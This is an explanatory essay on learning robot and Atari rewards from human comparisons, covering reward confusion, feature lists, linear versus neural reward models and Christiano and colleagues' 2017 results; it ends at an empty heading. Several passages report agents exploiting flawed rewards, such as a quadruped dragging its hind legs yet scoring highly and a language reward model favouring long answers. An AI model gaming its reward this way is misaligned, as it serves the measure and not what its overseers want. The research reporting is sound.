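Using every available measurement as a feature is a risky way to avoid missing one. In the reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, because the model could give each one weight that belonged on relevant features. The robot learned to fold its arm and spin, partly because high joint speeds had been slightly correlated with high reward.

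Tien and colleagues also tested a truly missing feature in a separate feeding experiment. When they hid the measurements of where the food had gone, success fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained with the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without these measurements, so the failure came from the reward model, which could not learn what the preferences were based on.

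A useful feature can be missing even when the measurements needed to compute it are present. In the itch task, larger networks and more comparisons did not produce a policy that scratched successfully. Adding one input that recorded whether the robot had just made a successful scratch sharply improved performance, although the network already had the measurements that define one.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to reduce reward confusion by choosing comparisons more carefully. In some of their grid worlds, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded runs end at the goal, still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal.

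Their algorithm picks the recorded run that should reduce its uncertainty most and places it in a complete ranking of the runs chosen so far. In a grid with lava, this raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7. The algorithm had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but the statistical evidence was modest, with five repetitions per task. Every method did poorly on the remaining task, walking to a particular door. The algorithm also depends on having some recorded runs that break the correlation.

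Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a person might add that they prefer a run "because it picks up the large box", which identifies the feature that mattered. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes the same kind of confusion in reward models for language models, which can learn to give long answers higher scores.

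### Asking about the right feature

Two methods from 2026 look for poorly determined weights in a linear reward and ask the person about them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If a person takes care to keep a cup upright, its tilt will be similar every time. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies widely, either the person doesn't care about the laptop or they were too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it.

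The robot compares each feature's variance with the variances expected from simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to that feature. A language model first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the weights, it uses the new demonstrations for those features and the original ones for the rest.

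In simulation, a robot arm started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features. It generally recovered the true reward faster when it asked about features it was uncertain about than when it asked about features at random. In a study with a real arm, 12 people gave corrective demonstrations in three conditions. The learned reward's performance, measured as a fraction of the range of true rewards, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the uncertain feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when the robot only showed its current behaviour.

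Much of this small gain came from how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, performance fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When every condition used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming the feature still matters, because otherwise the robot has no good reason to assume that the person attended to it. The robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test how well it detects one.

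In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks for comparisons instead of more demonstrations. It starts with a probability distribution over the weights, inferred from the original demonstrations. It discards what it inferred about the neglected features, so that all weights on them are equally plausible, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. It then picks the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the uncertainty now concerns the neglected features, the two behaviours tend to differ in those features.

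Across 20 simulated configurations, this method scored 13.0 percent higher than standard active preference learning after five questions and 11.3 percent higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent after four questions, came when a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove had learned too little about both its distance from a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

In a study with 12 people, changing the starting distribution and telling participants which feature to attend to each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it by more than the sum of the separate gains. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. As in the earlier study, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, mistakes in this list hurt learning because the robot discarded good information about any feature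 it wrongly classed as neglected.

Focusing on one feature for too long also caused problems. When the simulated demonstrations neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. The robot cannot learn how to balance one feature against the others from answers that concern only that feature. Merker and colleagues suggested widening the person's attention again once the robot has learned enough about the neglected feature.

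Both methods assume the list of candidate features is complete. If the list lacks distance from the person, the robot never computes how much that distance varies, so it cannot identify distance as something to ask about.

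## Why does it fail for simulated robots with many joints?

A designer who worries about leaving out a feature can cover the whole state space with generic ones. This works for a pole or a bicycle but not for a robot with many joints, because each added measurement multiplies the number of cells or bumps. Christiano and colleagues trained such robots, including the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant, on OpenAI Gym tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They scored behaviour with a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, but they said the standard tasks for these robots did not need a network. The case against a fixed list of features therefore rests on the new behaviours they taught, such as a backflip.

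### Cells in eleven dimensions

Dividing each of the bicycle's four state variables into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells. The Hopper's state has 11 measurements, so the same division gives 100 billion. The 2014 cart-pole learner used three Gaussian bumps per dimension, nine in all. Using three per dimension would require 177,147 for the Hopper and 129 million for the Half-Cheetah, which has 17 measurements. With only two intervals per measurement, the Hopper needs 2,048 cells, but the reward can then depend only on which way the torso leans, not how far.

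The robot would never visit most of the fine grid. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, reports that the Hopper took about 70 hours of simulated experience to learn to backflip. At 125 steps per second, the rate in the current version of the task, that is 31.5 million steps. Even if every step fell in a different cell, the robot would have visited only 0.03 percent of the cells. The person compared 900 pairs of clips, with each clip at most 60 steps long, and so saw at most 108,000 steps, or about one cell in a million.

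Cells that appear in no comparison keep a weight of zero, as the unvisited clusters did in the 2011 work. The score would therefore be zero almost everywhere the robot might go next and could not guide its search. For the cells that the person did see, 900 answers would be too few to set 108,000 separate weights.

Akrour and colleagues named this growth as the main limitation of their 2011 method. The method needs fewer clusters than a grid needs cells, because the robot creates a cluster only when its readings differ enough from all earlier ones. The number of clusters depends on the intrinsic dimension of the readings, which is the number of directions in which they vary independently. A Hopper that repeats the same hop traces a loop through its 11-dimensional space, which a short chain of clusters can cover. But a robot that is still learning also moves in many other ways. Halving the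 clustering threshold gives about four times as many clusters if the readings vary in two independent directions, and about 2,000 times as many if they vary in 11.

One proposed remedy was quad-trees, which split a cell into smaller ones only where the task needs finer detail. This would use fewer cells in unimportant regions, but the learner would first have to find out which regions those are.

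### Counting the degrees of freedom

Christiano and colleagues wrote that earlier systems had handled continuous tasks with "four degrees of freedom", whereas their own tasks had "dozens". A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot can move. The official documentation for Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, lists one velocity for each. The *Hopper* page lists six, because the torso can move horizontally, move vertically and rotate, and the thigh, leg and foot each turn at a joint. *Expanding Motor Skills through Relay Neural Networks* (2017) also gives six degrees of freedom for the hopper. The *Half Cheetah* page lists nine velocities, and the *Ant* page lists 14.

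| Robot | Motors | Degrees of freedom | Inputs | Cells, ten per input | Polynomial terms up to second degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle (2014) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10⁴ | 14 |
| Hopper | 3 | 6 | 11 | 10¹¹ | 77 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6 | 9 | 17 | 10¹⁷ | 170 |
| Ant, without contact forces | 8 | 14 | 27 | 10²⁷ | 405 |
| Ant, with contact forces | 8 | 14 | 111 | 10¹¹¹ | 6,327 |

None of these robots, including the Ant, the most complex in the 2017 experiments, has dozens of degrees of freedom. "Dozens" fits somewhat better as a count of state variables, which is the count that gives the bicycle four. The Ant has 27 state variables. Its input was longer because it also included the forces acting on each part of the body. Gym's older documentation gives 111 inputs, and the current version has 105.

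The simulated robots differed less from earlier tasks than "many joints" suggests, but enough to rule out a grid over the inputs. With ten divisions per input, going from four inputs to 11 multiplies the number of cells by ten million.

### A short list for the standard tasks

Not all generic features multiply in this way. One can instead take each input, the square of each input and the product of each pair. For n inputs this gives

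n + n(n + 1)/2

features, which is 11 + 66 = 77 for the Hopper. A weighted sum of them is a second-degree polynomial in the inputs but still a linear reward model.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the true rewards of all their robot tasks were second-degree polynomials of the inputs. If they were concerned only with these tasks, they wrote, "we could take a simpler approach to learning the reward function". They chose a neural network because it would also work for behaviours with more complex rewards.

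The Half-Cheetah task hardly requires even the squares and products. The standard reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large torques, but the researchers removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torques. That leaves forward speed, which is very nearly one of the 17 inputs, so a weight vector with a single nonzero entry expresses the goal.

The Hopper's standard reward also includes a bonus for each timestep without a fall. In the original task, a run ends when the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians. The researchers replaced these endings with penalties because the agent could have inferred something about the goal from an early ending. A penalty that starts abruptly at a threshold is not a polynomial, so the footnote is exactly right only if the penalties grew smoothly, for example with the square of the tilt.

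The 700 comparisons could provide at most 700 bits of information for fitting such a model. Setting the proportions between 77 weights to one of 100 levels each takes about 505 bits, which is within that limit. The same precision takes about 1,120 bits for the Half-Cheetah's 170 weights and about 42,000 for the Ant's 6,327. But most of the true weights are zero, and finding the one feature out of 170 that matters, together with its sign, takes fewer than nine bits in principle. In practice, the clips would also have to vary enough to distinguish speed from whatever changes along with it.

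The number of unknowns is a poor reason to prefer the network to the polynomial. If the network receives the Hopper's 11 measurements and three motor commands, it has 5,185 adjustable parameters, 67 times as many as the polynomial has weights. Christiano and colleagues did not test a polynomial model, so how well one would have performed is unknown.

A modest change to a task can give it a reward that the listed polynomial features cannot express. In *Expanding Motor Skills through Relay Neural Networks*, a hopper has to get up from lying on its back before it hops forward. Its reward includes the term 1/(1 + |θ|), where θ is the tilt of the torso. The term is 1 when the robot is upright and about 0.24 when it is upside down. No second-degree polynomial has this shape, but a designer can add the term as a feature.

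### What 700 comparisons achieved

The eight robot tasks were the Hopper, the Half-Cheetah, the Ant, a two-legged walker, a swimmer, a reaching arm and two versions of balancing a pole on a cart. The reward network had two layers of 64 units and scored each time step separately. Christiano and colleagues trained it on 700 comparisons from people or on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task.

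With 700 synthetic comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward. The researchers attributed this to the learned reward being positive for any behaviour that usually comes before high reward, so the agent received useful signals earlier.

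Answers from people ranged from half as efficient as synthetic answers to equally efficient, depending on the task. This result is less certain because each human curve shows only one run, while each synthetic curve averages five. One of the researchers gave the answers for the Half-Cheetah and the reaching arm, and contractors gave the rest.

The synthetic answers also contained no mistakes, which Lee and colleagues later criticised as unrealistic. They reimplemented the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and tested it on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Performance was often poor when the simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time.

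The simulated Ant learned clearly better from human answers than from synthetic ones. Contractors had instructions to prefer the ant that stood upright or, if neither did, the one whose body was higher, and to use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful for learning.

The improvement came from a criterion that the researchers had put into words, so this result doesn't show that a learned reward is better than a hand-coded one. The criterion, an upright torso, could be written with terms from the polynomial list. Four numbers describe the orientation of the Ant's torso. If x and y are the two for rotation about the horizontal axes, uprightness is 1 − 2(x² + y²), which is a weighted sum of two squares apart from the constant. A large weight on uprightness and a small one on speed would come close to the contractors'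 instructions.

The instructions for the other robots were just as explicit. For the Hopper, the contractors had to judge first how far its centre moved to the right and then how high it was. For the reaching arm, they had to rate an arm that stayed at an intermediate distance from the target above one that was near it half the time and far from it the other half. A penalty on squared distance gives the same order, because distances of 0 and 2 have an average square of 2, while a constant distance of 1 has an average square of 1. These experiments show that the network could learn from people's answers, but the people were applying criteria that a designer could have coded.

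The researchers also found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results on the robots if they had used single states instead of clips. In another test on the robots, they trained the network to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the outcome of a comparison. This worked much worse, probably because the rewards varied so much in size.

Researchers still use these robots and this kind of network. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes a small network that scores each state-action pair separately as the most common reward model in the field. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) uses one on the Half-Cheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker. Its simulated users judge clips by a weighted sum of three nonlinear descriptors, so a linear model given those descriptors could represent their preferences exactly. Success on such a benchmark shows that the network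 can recover features it was not given, but it doesn't show that a linear reward could not represent the preferences.

### A backflip from four features

Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots two behaviours for which no standard reward existed. The Hopper learned to do one backflip after another, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons, and the Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800. Each took under an hour, and the researchers made the comparisons themselves. They wrote that it was unclear how to engineer a reward by hand that would produce such behaviours.

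The post by OpenAI contains one for the backflip. Its authors, Amodei, Christiano and Ray, took two hours to write it. The reward at each step is

r = b · (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s),

where b is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, h is its height and s is its speed backwards along the ground. The term p adds up each motor's torque multiplied by the speed of its joint, so it is positive when the motors are driving the movement. If the torso rotates backwards at 5 radians per second at a height of 1 metre, with p and s at zero, the reward is 5 × 1.3 = 6.5.

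Multiplying out the bracket gives

r = 1 · b + 0.3 · bh + 0.1 · bp + 0.05 · bs.

This is a linear reward model with four hand-coded features and weights of 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Three of the features, b, bh and bs, are among the 77 polynomial terms for the Hopper. The fourth is a product of three quantities, one of them a torque. It would appear in a list of all products of up to three factors drawn from the 11 inputs and three torques, which has 679 entries.

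A linear reward can therefore produce a backflip, though OpenAI judged the result "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons. The difference is visible in the post's animations, but nobody measured it. The hand-written reward took only two hours, so a better list of features might have narrowed the gap. Comparisons were more practical because they took half the time and did not require anyone to work out what makes a backflip.

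The figure of 900 comparisons is also weak evidence of how hard the goal is to express. *PEBBLE* (2021) reports a Hopper backflip learned from 50 human answers. It kept a neural-network reward but had the agent practise varied movements before the first question and reuse its old experience whenever the reward changed.

### Scoring the order of the poses

In a backflip, the robot leaves the ground, turns over and lands on its foot, in that order. A sum of scores over separate states can't capture this order if the features describe only the robot's pose. A forward flip passes through the same poses in the opposite order, so it would have the same feature totals as a backflip and the same score, whatever the weights. A neural network that scored only poses would fail in the same way.

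The Hopper's state also includes velocities, however, so a single state shows which way the robot is rotating. Adding up the backward rotation speed over time gives the net angle turned. A backflip adds 2π radians, a forward flip subtracts 2π, and rocking back and forth adds nothing. At 125 steps per second, the term b adds about 785 to the total for each backflip, regardless of how fast the robot turns (up to 10 radians per second, where the simulator caps the measurement). The robot must pass through the poses in the right order to turn all the way over, so the reward doesn't have to include a term for each pose.

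The learned reward was also a sum over separate steps, and the Hopper still learned to do backflips, so additivity was not why a linear model could not describe this behaviour.

Rewarding the robot for landing upright requires another feature. Gymnasium sets no limits on the torso angle, which accumulates as the robot turns, so an upright Hopper can have an angle of 0, 2π or 4π. A second-degree polynomial in the angle has at most one peak, so it cannot peak at all three values. The cosine of the angle reaches its maximum of 1 at each of them. A designer would quickly think of using the cosine, but it is not on the list of polynomial features.

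Rewarding a robot for flipping once and then standing still requires memory. Without a count of completed turns, standing before the flip and standing after it are the same state, so a sum over states can't reward one more than the other. Designers solve this by adding information to the state. *PDM* (2026), which trains legged robots to do a forward flip, includes a flag in the input for whether the flip is complete. The trunk's target angle rises from 0 to 2π over a set interval, and a separate term rewards landing on the feet. The reward for each step can then depend on the stage of the flip, while the total is still a sum.

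### Which rotation to reward

Choosing features for a flip takes some knowledge of mechanics. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, trained a real one-legged robot to do a front flip. The robot has a thigh, a calf and a foot, but no torso. They divided the two-second motion into take-off, flight and landing, and compared three ways of rewarding rotation during flight.

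When rewarded for the rotation speed of its thigh, the robot rapidly bent and straightened its knee. The thigh reached 8.7 radians per second, but the robot never left the ground because the thigh and calf turned in opposite directions and the body as a whole did not rotate. When rewarded for angular momentum, the robot took off but kept its leg extended. It reached only 4.8 radians per second and did not complete the flip.

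The reward that worked used the rotation rate of the whole body, which is its angular momentum divided by its moment of inertia. A robot can raise this rate in the air by folding its leg, as a diver does by tucking. The robot was rotating at 7.4 radians per second when it left the ground. It then bent its knee, sped up to 10.6 radians per second and turned all the way over.

OpenAI's backflip reward also used the rotation speed of one body part, the torso, yet it succeeded, possibly because it counted rotation in full in both directions, so back-and-forth swings cancelled out. Kang and colleagues instead limited the reward in the flight phase to between −0.1 and 10. If the same limits applied when they rewarded the thigh, swinging it forwards added up to 8.7 per step, while swinging it back subtracted at most 0.1.

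The successful feature is a number computed from the robot's state, so a linear model could use it. But the moment of inertia depends on the masses and positions of all the body parts, so the feature's formula is not a second-degree polynomial of the joint angles and speeds. Someone had to recognise the knee-bending as a failure, work out its cause and write a new feature. Kang and colleagues also multiplied the rotation term by their other motion terms instead of adding it, much as OpenAI multiplied rotation by height. A linear model can represent either reward only if the designer includes the products as features.

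A language model can also draft such a list. *Text2Reward* (2023) includes a backflip reward for the Hopper that a model wrote from a description of the task. The reward adds four terms: the speed at which the foot joint turns, a penalty of 100 for touching the ground with anything but the foot, a penalty of 50 for moving too slowly, and the robot's horizontal speed. The first term uses the absolute value of the joint's speed, so it has the same value whichever way the joint turns.

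### Running on one leg

The one-legged Half-Cheetah needs different features. Its 17 inputs don't include the forces on its feet or the heights of its feet. A foot's height depends on the sines of the angles of the torso, thigh, shin and foot, so a second-degree polynomial can only approximate it. A designer with access to the simulator could read both heights directly and add a feature that is 1 when exactly one foot is on the ground.

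With that feature, a linear model might need only one other, forward speed. Suppose the robot can hop on one leg at 2 metres per second, run on both at 6, or stand still on one leg. If speed has a weight of 1 and the one-leg feature a weight of 5, the three behaviours score 7, 6 and 5 per step, so hopping is best. If the one-leg weight is below 4, running scores highest. Comparisons could find a suitable weight quickly if the feature was on the list.

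But the feature would have been hard to foresee, because nobody lists the number of feet on the ground for backflips, or the torso's rotation speed for running on one leg. The network learned both behaviours with the same architecture and settings. A robot with more joints can move in more ways that people would distinguish, so a list made for one goal covers a smaller share of them.

The same gap can appear in tasks that seem well specified. In *PEBBLE*, a simulated walker got the maximum score under a hand-engineered reward with an unintended gait that used only one of its two legs. The researchers then used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both.

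### Easier to recognise than to write

By 2026, language models had made features much easier to write. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, a system in which a language model writes a reward function as code, reads a summary of the training results and revises the code. Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated robot tasks.

Style of movement remained difficult. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has to trot, which requires diagonally opposite legs to move together. The robot instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs, but still earns a high reward for moving forward. In the paper's own system, one model takes videos of the trained robot and describes what looks wrong, and another then changes the reward.

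Sadikoglu and colleagues tested their system on seven tasks, including two gaits for the Ant. In the sideways crab walk, the Ant made the correct foot contacts 1.8 percent of the time when trained with Eureka's reward and 48 percent of the time when trained with theirs. For a creeping gait like a spider's, the figures were 1.0 and 36 percent. A third system, LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's comparisons between runs, reached 54 percent on the spider gait but scored zero on a trotting task with a different robot. Neither writing the reward nor learning it from comparisons was reliably better. Human judges preferred the behaviour from Sadikoglu and colleagues' system in 51 to 63 percent of pairings with the alternatives.

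## Why does it fail in Atari games played from pixels?

The Hopper's inputs include the height of its torso and the speed of each joint, so a designer can build a reward from them directly. In an Atari game the inputs are the brightness values of pixels, and no single pixel represents a ball, an enemy or a paddle. A reward that is linear in pixels cannot express a relation between two objects, such as a ball meeting a paddle. Researchers designed features that made linear methods far better at Atari games, but they used those features to predict future score, not to learn what a person wanted.

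### What a weight on a pixel can express

An Atari 2600 screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with 128 possible colours. Christiano and colleagues shrank each image to 84 by 84 pixels and gave the reward model four images at a time, so that the input also showed movement. Each input was therefore 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses the same format and specifies that the images are greyscale, with each number between 0 and 1.

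A linear reward model would give each pixel value a weight. A positive weight on a pixel near the centre of the screen raises the predicted reward when that pixel is brighter, whether the brightness comes from a ball, an enemy or an explosion.

Suppose a ball and a paddle can each be in row 1 or row 2, and the person wants them in the same row. The ball adds a₁ to the score when it is in row 1 and a₂ when it is in row 2, and the paddle likewise adds c₁ or c₂. The same terms apply if an object covers several pixels, because its contribution is the sum of the contributions of those pixels.

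| Ball | Paddle | Reward wanted | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Row 1 | 1 | a₁ + c₁ |
| Row 2 | Row 2 | 1 | a₂ + c₂ |
| Row 1 | Row 2 | 0 | a₁ + c₂ |
| Row 2 | Row 1 | 0 | a₂ + c₁ |

The scores in the top two lines add up to a₁ + a₂ + c₁ + c₂, which must equal 2. The scores in the bottom two lines add up to the same expression, which must equal 0, so no weights can satisfy both conditions. Adding a constant to every score does not help, because it changes both sums equally.

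The model cannot rank the four screens correctly. When the ball is in row 1, the person prefers the paddle in row 1, which requires c₁ > c₂. When the ball is in row 2, the person prefers the paddle in row 2, which requires c₂ > c₁. If the comparisons include both cases equally often, the best fit sets c₁ = c₂, and the person's correct answers look random, as they did in the example of the two roads.

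Some goals in Atari games don't depend on a relation of this kind. In Pong, a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, so a linear model could reward brightness in the columns behind that paddle. In Breakout, a fixed patch of the screen darkens when a brick disappears, and a linear model could detect this by subtracting the newest image from an older one. A linear reward over pixels might therefore come close to the score in some games, though Christiano and colleagues did not test one. It would fail if the person cared about hitting the ball with the paddle, which their instructions for Breakout listed first.

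### Products of pixels

Multiplying pixels together solves the ball-and-paddle problem. One feature is 1 when both objects are in row 1 and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for row 2. If both have a weight of 1, the reward is correct in all four cases, and it is still a weighted sum of features. The same recipe produced a list of 77 polynomial terms for the Hopper. For 28,224 pixels, the number of distinct pairs is

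28,224 × 28,223 / 2 ≈ 398 million.

The experiments in Atari games used 5,500 human comparisons, each of which provides little more than one bit of information. Most of the 398 million weights could be zero, as most of the Hopper's would have been, but many would still matter. On a screen with 84 rows, the ball and paddle need at least one product for each row, and more if either can also move sideways. Each product has its own weight, so a comparison in which the ball meets the paddle in row 10 provides no information about row 50. The indicator features for grid cells had the same weakness on a much smaller scale.

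### One detector for the whole screen

A convolutional network avoids this repetition by applying the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the image. In the two-row example, suppose a filter adds the brightness of the ball's pixel to that of the paddle's pixel in the same row, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. If both objects are in row 1, the filter gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 there and 0 in row 2. If they are in different rows, it gives 1 − 1 = 0 in both. Adding the two outputs gives the reward the person wanted.

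This works because the cut-off at zero makes the output nonlinear in the pixels. Without it, the sum would again be a weighted sum of pixels. Sharing the filter between rows makes learning faster, because the network has only one set of weights to learn, so comparisons from row 1 also improve its scores in row 2.

Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor with four convolutional layers of 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output for the reward. Each filter in the first layer covered a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in all four images, so it had 196 weights, and the 16 filters had 3,136 in total. Connecting each of 16 units to every pixel in those images would have taken 451,584 weights.

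Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they can detect larger patterns. For example, if one filter responds to a ball and another to a paddle, a third can use their outputs to detect when the two are close together. The layer of 64 units receives these results from the whole screen, so the predictor can still score the same event differently in different places.

### How far engineered features went

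Before deep networks, most work on Atari games used linear models over hand-designed features. The performance of such systems "heavily relies on the quality of the feature representation", according to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced a network that learned from the pixels instead.

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues tested five sets of features in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). The simplest, called Basic, divided the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and recorded which of the 128 colours appeared in each, giving 28,672 binary features. They pointed out that these features cannot represent interactions between objects. In the game Asterix, for example, it matters whether the green player is near a red object that can be collected.

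Another set, BASS, reduced the palette to eight colours and added every pair of tile features. It did statistically significantly better than Basic in 32 games and significantly worse in 18. The pairs could express relations, but only between two fixed places on the screen, so the agent had to relearn the same relation in every position.

Two other feature sets show that information about the game is not enough if the features are poor. The console's memory holds the full state of the game, including the timers and the positions of all the objects, in only 1,024 bits. An agent that received every bit and every pair of bits did no better overall than agents that used the screen. DISCO, which had the worst results of the five feature sets, was meant to find the objects on the screen and track their positions and speeds, but its detection was unreliable. In Seaquest, for instance, it put the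 oxygen bar in the same class as the fish.

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of the deep network's success came from its general structure. They built three parts of that structure into a fixed set of features and kept the linear model.

Their first features described relative position. A feature might be 1 whenever a yellow pixel lies three tiles below a red one, anywhere on the screen. In the ball-and-paddle example, a single feature, "a ball-coloured pixel level with a paddle-coloured one", replaces the separate products for each row. Machado (2016), in *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*, illustrated the benefit with a shooting game, where an agent can learn that a projectile just above its ship is bad without being hit in every possible place. With these features, the average score in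 Pong rose from about −19, which is close to losing every point, to 4.9, which is a win.

Next they added movement by comparing the positions of colours on the current screen with those five frames earlier. Finally, they grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "blobs" and measured the distances between blobs instead of tiles, because most objects in these games are small patches of one colour. The full set, called Blob-PROST, has 114,702,400 possible features, but most never occur. A frame of Pong, for example, contains about six blobs.

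The table gives average scores for the seven games that Christiano and colleagues later used. The last column shows scores for the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Google DeepMind trained on pixels.

| Game | Best of the five 2012 feature sets | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 929 | 1,902 | 6,846 |
| Breakout | 5.2 | 46.7 | 401.2 |
| Enduro | 129 | 257 | 302 |
| Pong | −19.0 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
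| Qbert | 614 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
| Space Invaders | 250 | 723 | 1,976 |

Blob-PROST also trained for much longer than the 2012 agents, so its features do not account for all the improvement over them. DQN won in six of these seven games, but they overstate its advantage. Over 49 games, Blob-PROST's median run out of 24 beat DQN in 21. Even this comparison somewhat favoured DQN, because its published scores came from one run per game, using the best weights found during training. Liang and colleagues still thought DQN was probably slightly better overall. They noted its advantage in shooting games and in games such as Breakout and Space Invaders, where the layout of the whole screen matters and features that describe pairs of objects are less useful.

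By late 2016, methods derived from DQN had reached higher scores than Blob-PROST, which Machado took as a sign that they were learning better representations. But researchers kept using Blob-PROST for some time, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) mentions work that combined it with a method for exploring difficult games.

### Predicting value is not learning a reward

All these linear agents received the game's score while they learned. Their features served a value function, which estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s:

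Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a).

Here θ is a vector of weights, and the agent chooses the action with the highest estimate. A linear reward model also multiplies features by weights, but it outputs the reward at the current step and has to learn that reward from a person's answers.

The two are related, because the value at one step equals the reward plus the discounted value at the next step. If s′ and a′ are the next state and action, then, on average,

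r = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) = θ · (φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, a′)).

If a linear value function were exact, the reward would be a linear function of the features at two consecutive steps. But Liang and colleagues learned only estimates of the values, and an agent can play well with inaccurate values if it still ranks its actions correctly. Their success therefore does not prove that a linear reward over Blob-PROST features would match the game score.

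A value function that is a weighted sum of fixed features can guide good play in many Atari games, which weakens the claim that the linear form itself was the obstacle. A value function often has to express more than a reward does. In Pong, the reward depends on whether the ball has just gone past a paddle, while the value also depends on where the ball is heading and whether the paddle can reach it. A weighted sum of similar features could therefore plausibly express many of the rewards. The pixel counterexample rules out a linear reward over pixels, but not one over relations between objects.

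Learning the weights from comparisons is a separate problem. Blob-PROST agents made 40 million decisions during training and received the change in score after each one. A person's 5,500 answers contain much less information, and there are more than 20,000 possible features for each answer. Only a small number of features may matter, because each one covers the whole screen, but neither Liang and colleagues nor Christiano and colleagues tried fitting a linear reward over these features to comparisons.

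The features also depended on knowledge of Atari graphics. They used nothing about the rules of a particular game, but they relied on objects being small, plainly coloured and seldom the same colour as their surroundings. Colour patches would identify objects poorly in ordinary video, such as footage of a kitchen.

### Seven games with the score hidden

Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black rectangle so that a network couldn't learn to read the reward off the screen. They also hid the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro. The agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended.

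Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging it. They then compared pairs of clips, each 25 time steps or about 1.7 seconds long, and chose the one in which better things happened. They were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, such as how many lives it had left. The 5,500 comparisons for each game took about five hours and covered at most 275,000 time steps, about half of one percent of the 50 million steps for which each agent trained.

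The researchers also trained agents on synthetic answers based on the game's score. Ibarz and colleagues later published rounded scores for six of the games. These appear to come from the agents trained on synthetic answers, because the score for Enduro is zero. The last column compares the agents with ones that learned from the actual score using the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Game | Score, 3,300 comparisons | Score, 5,500 comparisons | Compared with learning from the score |
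|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | Not given | Not given | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both learned little |

Even where the agents fell short, they learned a good deal. They often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and Christiano and colleagues reported that the Breakout score reached 50 with enough comparisons.

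Human answers were usually as useful as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly less useful, and often about as useful as 40 percent fewer synthetic answers. Each human result comes from a single run, while each synthetic result is an average of three. The researchers suggested that mistakes, disagreements between contractors and an uneven pace of answering might explain the difference. In Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

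In Enduro, training on people's answers worked better than training on the score. The player drives a racing car and scores by overtaking, but an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from. Synthetic answers had the same weakness because they were based on the score. The contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to improve on from the start. The agent trained on their answers outperformed the one trained on the score and did about as well as DQN.

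### What caused the weaker results

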